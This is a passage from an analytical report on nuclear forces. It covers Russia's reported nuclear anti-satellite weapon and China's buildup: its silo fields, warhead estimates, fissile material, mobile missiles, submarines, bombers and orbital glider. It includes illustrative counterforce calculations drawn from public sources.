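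This evidence is hard to judge. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Space Command and Germany's foreign intelligence service would neither confirm nor deny the story. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026), the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had not seen the report but considered it "hardly worth taking" seriously. He attacked the anonymous sourcing but did not flatly deny that the satellite exists. Russia's embassy in Berlin did reject the allegations, and PBS notes that Putin has said Russia has no intention of deploying nuclear weapons in space, which would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Russia advertised Sarmat and Burevestnik long before they were ready, but in this case foreign governments are describing a weapon that Russia disowns. At most, the public evidence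 supports a programme in development and possibly close to launch.

Stein attributes Russia's interest in nuclear anti-satellite weapons partly to Golden Dome, whose planned interceptors in low orbit would be vulnerable to them. But the programme, like Burevestnik, is older than Golden Dome. SWP writes that US intelligence has followed it for almost a decade. The war in Ukraine provides another motive, because Ukrainian forces rely on Starlink communication satellites and on images from commercial satellites. Stein reports that Russian military writers regard these satellites as legitimate targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thinks Russia wants the weapon to deter opponents who depend on space and to destroy their satellites if deterrence fails.

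The weapon could protect a Russian second strike by disabling radar satellites that search for mobile launchers, low-orbit sensors that track gliders and, eventually, interceptors in space. It would be less useful against the main US satellites that detect missile launches, because most orbit at about 36,000 km. Trapped radiation also takes hours or longer to disable most satellites, while a Russian ICBM reaches the United States in half an hour. Unless the initial burst of radiation disabled enough satellites at once, Russia would have to set off the bomb well before it launched its missiles. Stein says Russian planners do see the destruction of US satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. But the United States might take an early explosion as the start of a nuclear attack and strike Russia's missiles while they were still on the ground.

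## China's missile silos and warhead growth

US interceptors could not have stopped Russia's force even without its new weapons, but China started from a much weaker position. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, counts about 290 Chinese warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020 China has built or started building about 350 missile silos, and its stockpile has roughly doubled, to an estimated 620 warheads.

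### The force of 2019

China had built its small force with the Soviet Union in mind. Zhang, who draws on little-used Chinese-language sources, writes that the Soviet Union became China's main threat after the border clashes of 1969. In the 1980s Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, so they stopped enlarging the force and stopped producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that warheads need. The United States was by then almost an ally, and China had very little ability to retaliate against it.

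Before the build-up, China's only silo-based ICBM was the DF-5, a large liquid-fuelled missile that entered service in 1981. China had 18 silos for it. If each US warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, aiming two at each of the 18 would leave fewer than one silo intact on average. China's submarine missiles could not reach the continental United States from nearby waters, so retaliation against most American cities depended on road-mobile missiles.

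In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and found that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike had long been far from assured. Wu inferred that Chinese leaders set a very low standard for effective deterrence, under which it was enough for an attacker to doubt that it could destroy every missile. Glaser and Fetter's example, in which 25 mobile missiles survive, is more favourable to China, but it assumes that China disperses its launchers in time. Any such result depends on how many launchers the United States could find, which outsiders cannot measure.

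### Three fields and thirty mountain silos

In June 2021, Warrick reported in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* that researchers in California had found 119 construction sites near Yumen in commercial satellite images. Analysts soon found two more silo fields. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues say construction began in March 2020 and count 320 silos in all.

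| Field | Location | Silos | Area (sq km) | Underground sites found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Gansu province | 120 | 1,110 | One, under construction |
| Hami | Eastern Xinjiang | 110 | 1,030 | Two, complete |
| Yulin | Near Ordos, Inner Mongolia | 90 | 830 | None |

The silos are for solid-fuelled missiles of the DF-31 family, which can reach most of the continental United States. They stand about 3 km apart, so one warhead cannot destroy two. By Press's figures, a 335-kiloton warhead destroys a silo within about 234 metres. A warhead exploding midway between two silos would have to destroy them from 1.5 km away, which would take a yield of about 88 megatons, larger than that of any bomb ever exploded.

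China is also building 30 silos for the DF-5 in three mountainous areas further east, which would raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. One version of the DF-5 carries up to five warheads, and the newest carries a single warhead of several megatons. Together, the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs and equal about three-quarters of the US ICBM force.

A Reuters investigation, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026), found more than 80 pads in the silo fields that mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries could use. It also found bunkers and sites that may serve for satellite communications, command and electronic warfare. Three analysts assessed images of the sites for Reuters, which interprets the network as protection for a second strike. Air defences would help mainly against aircraft and cruise missiles,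 since few batteries can stop an ICBM warhead.

Most of the silos are far inland. Kristensen and colleagues say the fields are beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons. Stealth bombers could carry conventional weapons further, but a small bomber fleet could not hit 320 hardened silos before China could react.

### What China has admitted

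China said almost nothing about the fields for five years. After the discovery, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* noted that the government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were missile silos. When the Pentagon described all three fields in 2023, the Chinese defence ministry accused it of sensationalising "the nonexistent", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025), but did not specifically deny building them. Some intelligence experts speculated that China wanted foreigners to find the Xinjiang field, because it lies near a detention camp that they were already watching, but nobody has offered any evidence for this beyond the location.

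China gave the first official hint of its silo build-up in September 2025, when it displayed a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ" at a military parade in Beijing. The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo. CSIS's *Parading China's Nuclear Arsenal Out of the Shadows* argues that the parade made it safer for Chinese academics to discuss the build-up. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the government's white paper on arms control, published two months after the parade, still did not acknowledge the expansion.

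A clearer statement came in July 2026 from Cui Daohu, a military engineer in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In a Chinese state television documentary, he described building new missile silos and called them "strategic trump cards". He said each finished position allowed China to deploy more strategic weapons, and that the sites could withstand an attack and support a counterattack. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, relayed his remarks from a South China Morning Post report on the documentary.

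In September 2026, the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026) called Cui's comment the first public one on the silo project by a source directly linked to the Chinese state. But Cui did not name the missile, and RT says the description points to silos for the DF-5. If so, Cui was talking about the mountain silos, and China has still not openly acknowledged the three desert fields.

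### What 320 silos cost an attacker

Anyone with satellite images can locate these silos, and modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy them. The silos can still help China, because an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. The table shows an illustrative attack in which every silo holds a missile with one warhead, each attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and China does not fire until the attack has landed. As in the earlier examples, 80% of surviving missiles work, and the United States spreads 44 interceptors evenly among the arriving warheads. Each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target.

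| Attacking warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos that survive | Warheads that reach US defences | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 64 | 51 | 29 |
| 2 | 640 | 13 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 960 | 3 | 2 | Almost none |

The silos do not give China a secure second strike by themselves. An attacker using 640 warheads could destroy all but about 13 of them, and present US defences might then stop nearly everything China launched from those. But if decoys worked against the interceptors, ten warheads would get through, which is Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold for meaningful damage limitation. The number of surviving silos also depends on each warhead's chance of destroying its target. Two warheads per silo would leave about 29 silos if that chance were 70%, and three if it were 90%.

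The silos benefit China mainly by increasing the number of warheads an attacker would have to use. The New START treaty allowed the United States 1,550 deployed warheads, and an attack on the silos with 640 would use about two-fifths of them. The United States would need some of the rest to attack China's mobile missiles, bases and command posts. Glaser and Fetter estimate that destroying 25 moving launchers would take 100 to 300 warheads, so the remainder could run out quickly. The United States would also want to keep enough warheads to deter Russia.

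A silo field is least attractive to attack when each missile carries only one warhead. The 640 warheads would destroy about 307 single-warhead Chinese missiles, so the attacker would use about two warheads for every one it destroyed. Against Russia's planned Sarmat force, 138 warheads could destroy 460. China's DF-5 silos are more like Sarmat's, because some of their missiles carry five warheads.

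### Full and empty silos

China could impose much of this burden without filling every silo. Shortly after the discovery, TWZ's *Is China Reviving America's Cold War-Era "Shell Game" ICBM Deployment Strategy?* suggested that China might spread a few missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to target all of them. Under Jimmy Carter, the United States similarly planned to move 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, but Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan. TWZ's *A Guide To China's Growing Long-Range Nuclear Missile Arsenal* still treats empty silos as a possibility.

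Suppose 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles and the attacker can use 200 warheads against them. If it knows which silos are loaded, it can fire two warheads at each, and about four missiles survive. If it doesn't know, it can hit only 200 of the 320 silos, with one warhead each. Each missile then has a 62.5% chance of being attacked and a 50% chance of being destroyed, so about 50 survive.

The advantage of empty silos shrinks if the attacker has many warheads. With 640, it can fire two at every silo without knowing which are loaded, and again only about four of the 100 missiles survive. If China had filled all 320 silos, 13 missiles would have survived. Empty silos therefore save China the cost of missiles and use up the attacker's warheads, but they don't fully substitute for loaded ones.

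The trick also works only if China can load and move missiles without being seen. The Pentagon has published an estimate of how many silos are loaded, which suggests that US intelligence has some way of telling. But it may know only roughly how many missiles have arrived at each field, and an attacker would need to know which silos they went into.

### How many silos hold missiles

The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military states China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading at any of the three fields. As they point out, this doesn't prove the Pentagon wrong. Commercial satellites photograph each silo only occasionally, and the US government has better satellites and other sources. The Pentagon has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot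 check the figure.

The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese ICBM launchers, including silos and vehicles, but only 400 missiles for them, so at least 150 launchers must be empty. If all the empty launchers are silos in the desert fields, at most 170 silos there are loaded. Kristensen and colleagues use a lower count of 475 launchers and think that over 300 may have missiles. They also see construction continuing at all three fields, which may be some years from full operation.

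A silo that holds a missile may still lack a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles, in regional depots and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China had about 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026, up from 24 a year before (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). Those 34 are about 5% of the stockpile. US government sources think some missiles in the new silos may have warheads, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

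The attack calculation assumes that the warheads are in the silos. If they are not, a surprise attacker could target the much smaller number of storage sites and largely ignore the silos. Deep tunnels are hard to destroy, but collapsing their entrances might keep the warheads from reaching the silos in time. Kristensen and colleagues answer that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension or conventional war, in which China would have time to fit its warheads. That is a reasonable expectation for a war over Taiwan, but Chinese leaders would have to give the order early enough, and the United States might mistake the movement of warheads for preparation to strike first.

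New underground sites at China's missile silo fields could let crews fit warheads faster. The two at Hami were complete by the end of 2023, and workers have been digging another at Yumen since early 2025, next to what Kristensen and colleagues believe is the field's headquarters. They think such sites could store warheads, which would need shelter from the desert's heat, floods and dust. Crews would then probably fit warheads to missiles at the fields, instead of waiting for a regional depot to deliver missiles with warheads already attached.

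### Faulty lids and dismissed generals

Some silos may not have worked when China built them. In early 2024 US officials disclosed an intelligence assessment that corruption had damaged the Rocket Force and the industry supplying it. According to the assessment, the failures included lids on some silos that would not open properly for a launch. A missile in such a silo might survive an attack but be useless for retaliation.

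Satellite images offer some support for this account. In April and May 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw temporary covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for a crew to load missiles under them, but they could have protected open silos while workers repaired or replaced the lids. The Pentagon believes the corruption investigation probably led to repairs and so increased the readiness of the force. The silos may therefore be in better condition now than they were in 2023.

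In July 2023 China's leaders removed the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, the Communist Party's senior representative in the force, and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. They dismissed the defence minister that October. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make it unlikely that Xi Jinping would hand nuclear warheads to the military under normal circumstances. If so, doubts about the officers could keep many silos unarmed in peacetime even after China has repaired the silo lids and delivered the missiles.

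### Where the figure of 620 comes from

China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate it by identifying launchers, judging how many have a nuclear role and assigning warheads to each of those. Their total of 620 warheads for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Silos in the three desert fields | 320 | 150 |
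| DF-5 silos, including five entering service | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile ICBMs | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range land-based missiles for regional targets | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads produced for future weapons | – | 19 |

The 150 warheads assigned to the desert silos are the least certain part of the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues. They say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads unless they assign a large number to those silos. Without the 150, their total would be about 470 instead of 620. Their estimate is therefore not independent of the Pentagon's, and the agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. SIPRI also gives 620, but Kristensen and Korda contribute to its estimates.

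Estimates of the starting point also differ. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, while Zhang put it at 290 in 2019. The arsenal has nearly tripled by the Pentagon's count and slightly more than doubled by Zhang's. Growth is very rapid by either count, and commercial satellite images show the new launchers.

Warhead growth seems to have slowed recently. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 400 warheads in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. Its 2025 report said the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because China was producing warheads more slowly. SIPRI's figures show an increase of only 20 in the year to January 2026. China may already have warheads ready for missiles and silos it has not finished, and so have less need to hurry. A technical problem or a revised US estimate could also explain the slowdown.

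### The road to 1,000 warheads

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It first projected this in 2021, along with up to 700 warheads by 2027. In 2022 it also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023.

China had 620 warheads in January 2026. To reach the projected 1,000 by January 2030, it would have to add about 95 a year, which would mean returning to roughly its fastest recent pace. At its 2019–2026 average of about 47 a year, it would have roughly 810 by then. At the most recent annual increase of 20, it would have 700.

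Filling the silos would not be enough, because it would bring China's total only to between 800 and just over 900 warheads. Putting a single-warhead missile in every desert silo would take about 170 more warheads than Kristensen and colleagues have assigned to them. Another 25 DF-5 silos would add between 25 and 125, depending on the version of the missile. The rest would have to come from submarines, bombers, more mobile missiles or missiles that carry several warheads.

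The number of warheads on each missile is a major uncertainty. In 2023 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, suggested that the DF-31A could carry more than one. Kristensen and colleagues doubt it, because China would need a smaller warhead and the extra weight would shorten the missile's range. If the desert silos eventually held missiles with three warheads each, they alone would need 960 warheads, but each silo would become a more valuable target.

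Earlier US forecasts are a reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and could have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s, less than half the 1999 projection.

The 1984 forecast went wrong at about the time when, by Zhang's account, China's leaders decided they had enough weapons. Analysts had estimated how many weapons China could build without accounting for how many its leaders wanted. Forecasters could make the same mistake now. The Pentagon has also underestimated how fast the stockpile would grow. In 2020 it expected the stockpile to at least double within a decade, but two years later it already counted more than 400 warheads. Current forecasts rest on better evidence than those of the 1980s because hundreds of silos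 now exist, but an empty silo does not show whether or when China will build a warhead for it.

Kristensen and colleagues note that the highest US projection for China, 1,500 warheads, is less than half of the present US stockpile, which includes weapons in storage. A force of that size could still do far more damage after absorbing a first strike than China's 2019 force could.

### Plutonium, uranium and old designs

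A modern thermonuclear warhead normally has two stages. The first is a plutonium explosion, made more powerful by a small amount of tritium gas. It sets off the second stage, which usually contains highly enriched uranium. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons.

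Plutonium appears to be the tighter limit. Outside analysts often assume that each warhead uses about 4 kg, in which case China's 2.9-tonne stock would be enough for 725. At 3 kg each, it would be enough for almost 970. China has not disclosed how much its warheads use, so the stock could support anything from a modest increase on today's arsenal to roughly the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon projects. Kristensen and colleagues accept that 1,000 is possible by about 2030, but say that adding another 1,000 by 2035 would require new material.

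China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, though the Pentagon dates the end of large-scale production to the early 1990s. A new supply could come from two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium while generating electricity. If both work as planned, they could by some estimates yield more than 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 3 to 4 kg per warhead, that is enough for 80 to 110 warheads, close to the 100 a year China would need to add to grow from 1,000 warheads in 2030 to 1,500 in 2035.

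Progress on the reactors has been slow. The first began running at low power in mid-2023 and was probably still being tested in early 2025. Other countries have had serious trouble with similar reactors. China also needs plants to separate the plutonium from used fuel. It has completed a demonstration plant in Gansu and is building two larger ones, which it expects to finish between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

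China insists that the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapon material, but the Pentagon believes China intends to use them to make material for warheads. The dispute is harder to settle because China has not reported its separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. There is less dispute about uranium and tritium. China reportedly started two large new enrichment plants in 2023, and the Pentagon says China is expanding tritium production. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years, so a larger arsenal needs a steady supply.

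Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than many analysts assume. China can also fill its silos without new warhead designs because, according to Zhang, the build-up uses designs that China completed before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. New tests would matter more if China wanted a much smaller warhead, for instance to put several on one DF-31 missile.

In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. China denied it. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests had recorded two small seismic events near the site on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. A Norwegian monitoring institute could not rule out a small earthquake. Satellite images show new tunnels and buildings at Lop Nur, so China may be preparing to test again, but it can keep adding warheads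 of its existing types without further tests.

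## China's mobile missiles, submarines and orbital glider

An attacker knows where every silo is, but China also puts missiles on trucks, submarines and bombers, and it has tested a glider that can fly most of the way around the Earth. Of these, only the truck-mounted missiles can now threaten most American cities after a first strike, and only if they leave their bases in time. The submarines are in service, but they are noisy, and their missiles cannot reach most of the United States from protected waters. The bombers lack the range, and there is no public evidence that China has deployed the glider.

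### Missiles on trucks

Kristensen and colleagues count 132 mobile ICBM launchers. About 24 carry the DF-31A and 28 the DF-41, which leaves about 80 for the DF-31AG. The DF-31AG is thought to be the same missile as the DF-31A, with one warhead and a range of 11,200 km, but its eight-axle truck handles better off-road. The DF-41 entered service around 2020 and can carry up to three warheads. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* gives it a range of 12,000 to 15,000 km. At 15,000 km, it could reach any American city from anywhere in China.

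China showed four launchers marked DF-61 at its September 2025 parade. They looked identical to DF-41 launchers, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the missile may be a slightly modified DF-41. The four apparently came from a brigade at Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, where a satellite image from March 2026 shows a launcher that could be either type. The Pentagon's 2025 report does not mention the DF-61 because the parade took place too late for the report to cover it (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). It is not known whether any DF-61s are in service.

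China has some experience of test-firing its mobile missiles. In September 2024 a crew on Hainan island fired a road-mobile DF-31B about 11,000 km, to a point near French Polynesia. Erickson (2025) describes the launch as China's first ICBM test into the open ocean since 1980. That December, according to Korda, China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a force under attack would need to do.

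### Tunnels and open roads

China expanded its underground shelters for missiles in the mid-1980s and sped up the work after the 1991 Gulf War, when US aircraft showed how precisely they could bomb. CSIS reports a US estimate that there are thousands of these shelters. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some of the sheltered launchers from being fired in retaliation.

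Tunnels probably protect China's mobile launchers, but they do less to protect its ability to fire them. A launcher has to come out to fire, and an attacker who knows where the entrances are can try to collapse them. In the alert sequence that Kristensen and colleagues describe, mobile units enter their launch sites only at the fifth of six stages, after a preparatory order from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Most units would also have to collect their warheads first.

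Once outside, a launcher relies on movement. If it averages 40 km per hour, it can be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position when an ICBM arrives half an hour later. That circle covers about 1,250 square kilometres. A 455-kiloton warhead exploding in the air might wreck a truck within about 5 km, so covering the whole circle would take at least 16 warheads. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and arrives in ten minutes, the launcher can move less than 7 km, and four warheads are enough to cover the smaller circle.

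These numbers are roughly in line with Glaser and Fetter's estimate of between a few and a dozen warheads for each moving launcher. The DF-31AG's better truck matters because an attacker need only hit the roads within the circle if a launcher keeps to paved roads. But even the newer truck cannot cross every field or bridge, and its crew has to receive orders by radio without revealing its location. The calculation assumes that the attacker loses sight of the launcher. If satellites or drones could follow it continuously and update the aim of weapons in flight, moving would help much less.

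China would need about 25 launchers, roughly a fifth of its mobile force, to survive in order to get ten warheads through, which is Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold. This again assumes that 80% of the missiles work, that decoys fail, and that each of the 44 US interceptors has a 50% chance of a hit. It also assumes that the surviving launchers carry an average load. If only 13 survived, about two warheads would get through. Keeping a fifth of the force looks achievable after several days of rising tension, but much less certain if a surprise attack catches the launchers in their garrisons.

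### Submarine missiles and their reach

A submarine at sea has no fixed position for an enemy to target. China has six Type 094 ballistic missile submarines, each with 12 missiles, based mainly at Longpo on Hainan. Two more are expected to join the fleet soon, according to Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* (2026).

The submarines first carried the JL-2 missile, which has a range of about 7,200 km. Its replacement, the JL-3, can fly roughly 10,000 km. Kristensen and colleagues write that China has been replacing the missiles as each submarine comes in for overhaul, and cite a Pentagon estimate that the change is now complete. The table gives approximate distances from two areas where the submarines might shelter in a war.

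| Target | From waters near Hainan | From the Bohai Sea, off northern China |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 11,100 km | 8,600 km |
| Los Angeles | 12,300 km | 9,900 km |
| Washington | 13,600 km | 11,200 km |

The JL-2 cannot reach any of these cities from Hainan or the Bohai Sea. The JL-3 would fall about 1,000 km short of Seattle if fired from Hainan, but it can reach the west coast from the Bohai Sea. Kristensen and colleagues therefore say it can reach only the north-west of the continental United States from Chinese waters. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, writes that it can reach most of the country, which would require a range well above 10,000 km. To hit Washington, DC, a submarine would have to sail past north-eastern Japan.

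### Noise and protected waters

Sailing that far is dangerous for a noisy submarine. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094s were 100 times as loud as the quietest US and Russian missile submarines. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a source 100 times as powerful can be heard ten times as far away. Later Type 094s are probably quieter, though nobody outside China has published measurements.

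In a war, China would therefore probably keep its submarines in a "bastion", an area of sea that its own ships and aircraft defend. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), by the US Navy's intelligence chief, lists protecting missile submarines among the purposes of Chinese undersea warfare. The South China Sea is deep enough to hide in, but too far from the United States for the JL-3 to reach the west coast. The Bohai Sea is close enough, but it averages less than 20 m deep, and a large submarine could barely submerge in much of it. The defending ships and aircraft would also give an enemy some idea of where to look.

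China may be preparing to use its northern waters more. Since May 2025, satellites have periodically photographed a Type 094 at Jianggezhuang, an old submarine base on the Yellow Sea, where none had appeared for almost a decade. Kristensen and colleagues say the purpose is unclear.

### Empty patrols

The Pentagon describes China's submarine patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous". But on 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six submarines in port, four at Longpo and two at a shipyard. An attack that day could have destroyed the entire sea-based force.

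It is also uncertain whether China's submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that they do, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. China's leaders have been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed forces in peacetime, and warheads are harder to supervise on a submarine than in a depot. In July 2025 state television showed a sailor on patrol promising to fire "without hesitation" if ordered, but this does not establish whether the submarine's missiles carried nuclear warheads.

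After a surprise attack, a Chinese submarine at sea without warheads would have to return to port to collect them, and the attacker would presumably have destroyed the port. In a slower crisis, China could arm several submarines before they sailed.

If one submarine fired its 12 missiles at Seattle from the Bohai Sea, fewer than one warhead would get through on average, assuming that each missile carried one warhead and no decoys worked. About ten of the missiles would work, and they would cross south-western Alaska on the way. Alaska has 40 of the 44 US interceptors, and the defence could fire four at nearly every missile. Two submarines would get about four warheads through under the same assumptions. The submarine force is more useful as an addition to the mobile missiles, because every interceptor fired at a JL-3 is unavailable against a DF-41.

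### The Pacific test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. In Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a defence ministry spokesman called the launch routine training and said it had achieved the expected results. China did not name the missile or the submarine. Pacific Forum's *China's submarine launched missile test* (2026) notes that a Chinese military post showed the JL-2 and JL-3 side by side, apparently to keep the missile's identity unclear.

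The missile was probably a JL-2. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was, as does a senior Taiwanese intelligence official cited by Liang. It flew more than 7,200 km, which matches the JL-2's maximum range. The missile expert Étienne Marcuz told Naval News that a shortened JL-3 flight would be surprising, since China had already sent an ICBM more than 11,000 km in 2024. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age*, however, reports that the missile was widely assumed to be a JL-3. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish the two, and the Australian naval analyst Alex Luck thinks the JL-3 may simply be a JL-2 with more range.

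Whichever it was, the flight gave China data it could not get at home. Its submarine missiles normally land in western China, too close to the launch point for a realistic intercontinental path. A full-range flight shows how the warhead behaves at the speed and angle of a real re-entry, and how far it lands from its target.

The test showed less about whether the submarine could survive in a war. The Taiwanese official said it had surfaced before firing, which would expose it to radar and aircraft in wartime. One of China's photographs shows the missile coming out of the sea, which suggests an underwater launch, and no independent evidence has settled which account is right. According to CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026), navigation warnings suggest that China also considered a launch from the Bohai Sea, over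 Japan. That would have been a better rehearsal for an attack on the continental United States.

Xinhua posted on 17 October that China's nuclear submarines had reached their third generation and had successfully test-fired a strategic missile, but it did not identify the submarine that fired. Some news reports concluded from the post that a new class of submarine had fired the missile. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) treated it as confirmation that a third-generation submarine was involved, since analysts class the Type 094 as second-generation.

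The third-generation missile submarine would be the Type 096, which Luck ruled out in July because there was no sign that China had launched one. A large new submarine appeared in satellite images in 2026, but Sutton (2026), in *Chinese Small Sail Sub*, judges its hull too small for a Type 096 and not tall enough for the JL-3. An improved Type 094 remains the most likely candidate.

The Type 096 could remove the main weaknesses of the present fleet. Some experts expect it to be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines, reportedly with Russian help on its propulsion. Brookes expects it to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s and to be able to hit "large portions" of the United States from Chinese waters, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Boosts Output of Advanced Nuclear-Armed Subs, US Navy Says* (2026). If it could do so from deep water near Hainan, it would not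 have to leave safer waters to bring those targets within range.

### The H-6N bomber

China also has an air-launched nuclear ballistic missile, the JL-1, carried by the H-6N bomber. JL is short for Jinglei, and the missile is unrelated to China's submarine-launched missiles, which are named Julang. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in August 2024 that China had deployed the JL-1, a year before China showed it in public. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously estimate 20 bombers with up to 20 missiles.

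A bomber can take off when an attack seems imminent and return if the warning is false. The H-6N's main base, at Neixiang in central China, also has tunnels wide enough to shelter the aircraft. But the H-6N lacks intercontinental range even with refuelling in flight, and the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command described China in February 2026 as "a regional bomber force at best". The Pentagon thinks the missile it carries would suit a low-yield warhead, for a limited strike in Asia. The H-6N adds to the threat against US bases there but does little to help China retaliate against American cities.

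### A glider that takes the long way round

In July 2021 China launched a glide vehicle on a path around the Earth. The Pentagon says it flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes, further and longer than any earlier Chinese land-attack weapon, and came close to hitting its target. Those figures give an average speed of at most 6.7 km per second, compared with 7.8 in a low orbit, which fits a vehicle that slowed in the atmosphere at the end of its flight. China's foreign ministry said the test was of a reusable spacecraft.

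A weapon that combines orbit and glide could approach the United States from the south, where radar coverage is thin because the main US warning radars watch the Arctic and the oceans to the east and west. From central China, the northern route to Washington is about 12,000 km long. The southern route is about 28,000 km, which takes an hour at orbital speed. Even a south-facing radar could detect an object 160 km up only from about 1,400 km away, three minutes before it passed overhead.

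The interceptors are also badly placed. Those in Alaska are more than 6,000 km from Miami, so the United States would have to launch them while the weapon was still far to the south and its target unknown. Near the end of its flight, the glider drops too low for midcourse interceptors and can turn towards a different city. Infrared satellites can still detect the launch of a large rocket wherever it is going.

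The Soviet orbital weapon, in service from 1969 to 1983, was meant to exploit the same gap. The Soviet Union began testing it in the mid-1960s and deployed 18 in silos at Baikonur. Its warhead could not glide, so its path was predictable once the braking engine fired. US infrared satellites removed much of its surprise in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such weapons in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force.

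China could revive the idea with better technology, but it has not visibly gone beyond testing. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China was "probably" developing such a system, and Kristensen and colleagues do not include one in their count of deployed forces. CSIS suggests that the vehicle could stay in orbit for an extended period. If it completed at least one orbit carrying a nuclear warhead, it would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which China has joined.

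Like Avangard, the orbital glider would not protect its rocket before launch. Against today's 44 interceptors, 25 surviving missile trucks would be more useful to China than a handful of orbital gliders. The gliders would become more useful if the United States built hundreds of interceptors facing north, because it would then have to defend against attacks from the south as well.

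## China's move towards launch on warning

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) suggests that Chinese leaders might have waited days or weeks, long enough to establish who had attacked and on what scale. Waiting makes sense for missiles hidden in tunnels, but much less sense for missiles in silos that the United States can locate.

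In the earlier case, 100 of the desert silos hold armed missiles and the United States fires two warheads at each. If China waits until the attack lands, only about three missiles survive and work, and US interceptors probably stop them all. If China fires all 100 before the attack lands, 80 work and about 58 get through. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* similarly finds, using its own model, that even if China filled and armed all its new silos, no more than two or three ICBMs would be expected to survive a first strike unless China could launch while the attack was on its way.

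### Five steps in half an hour

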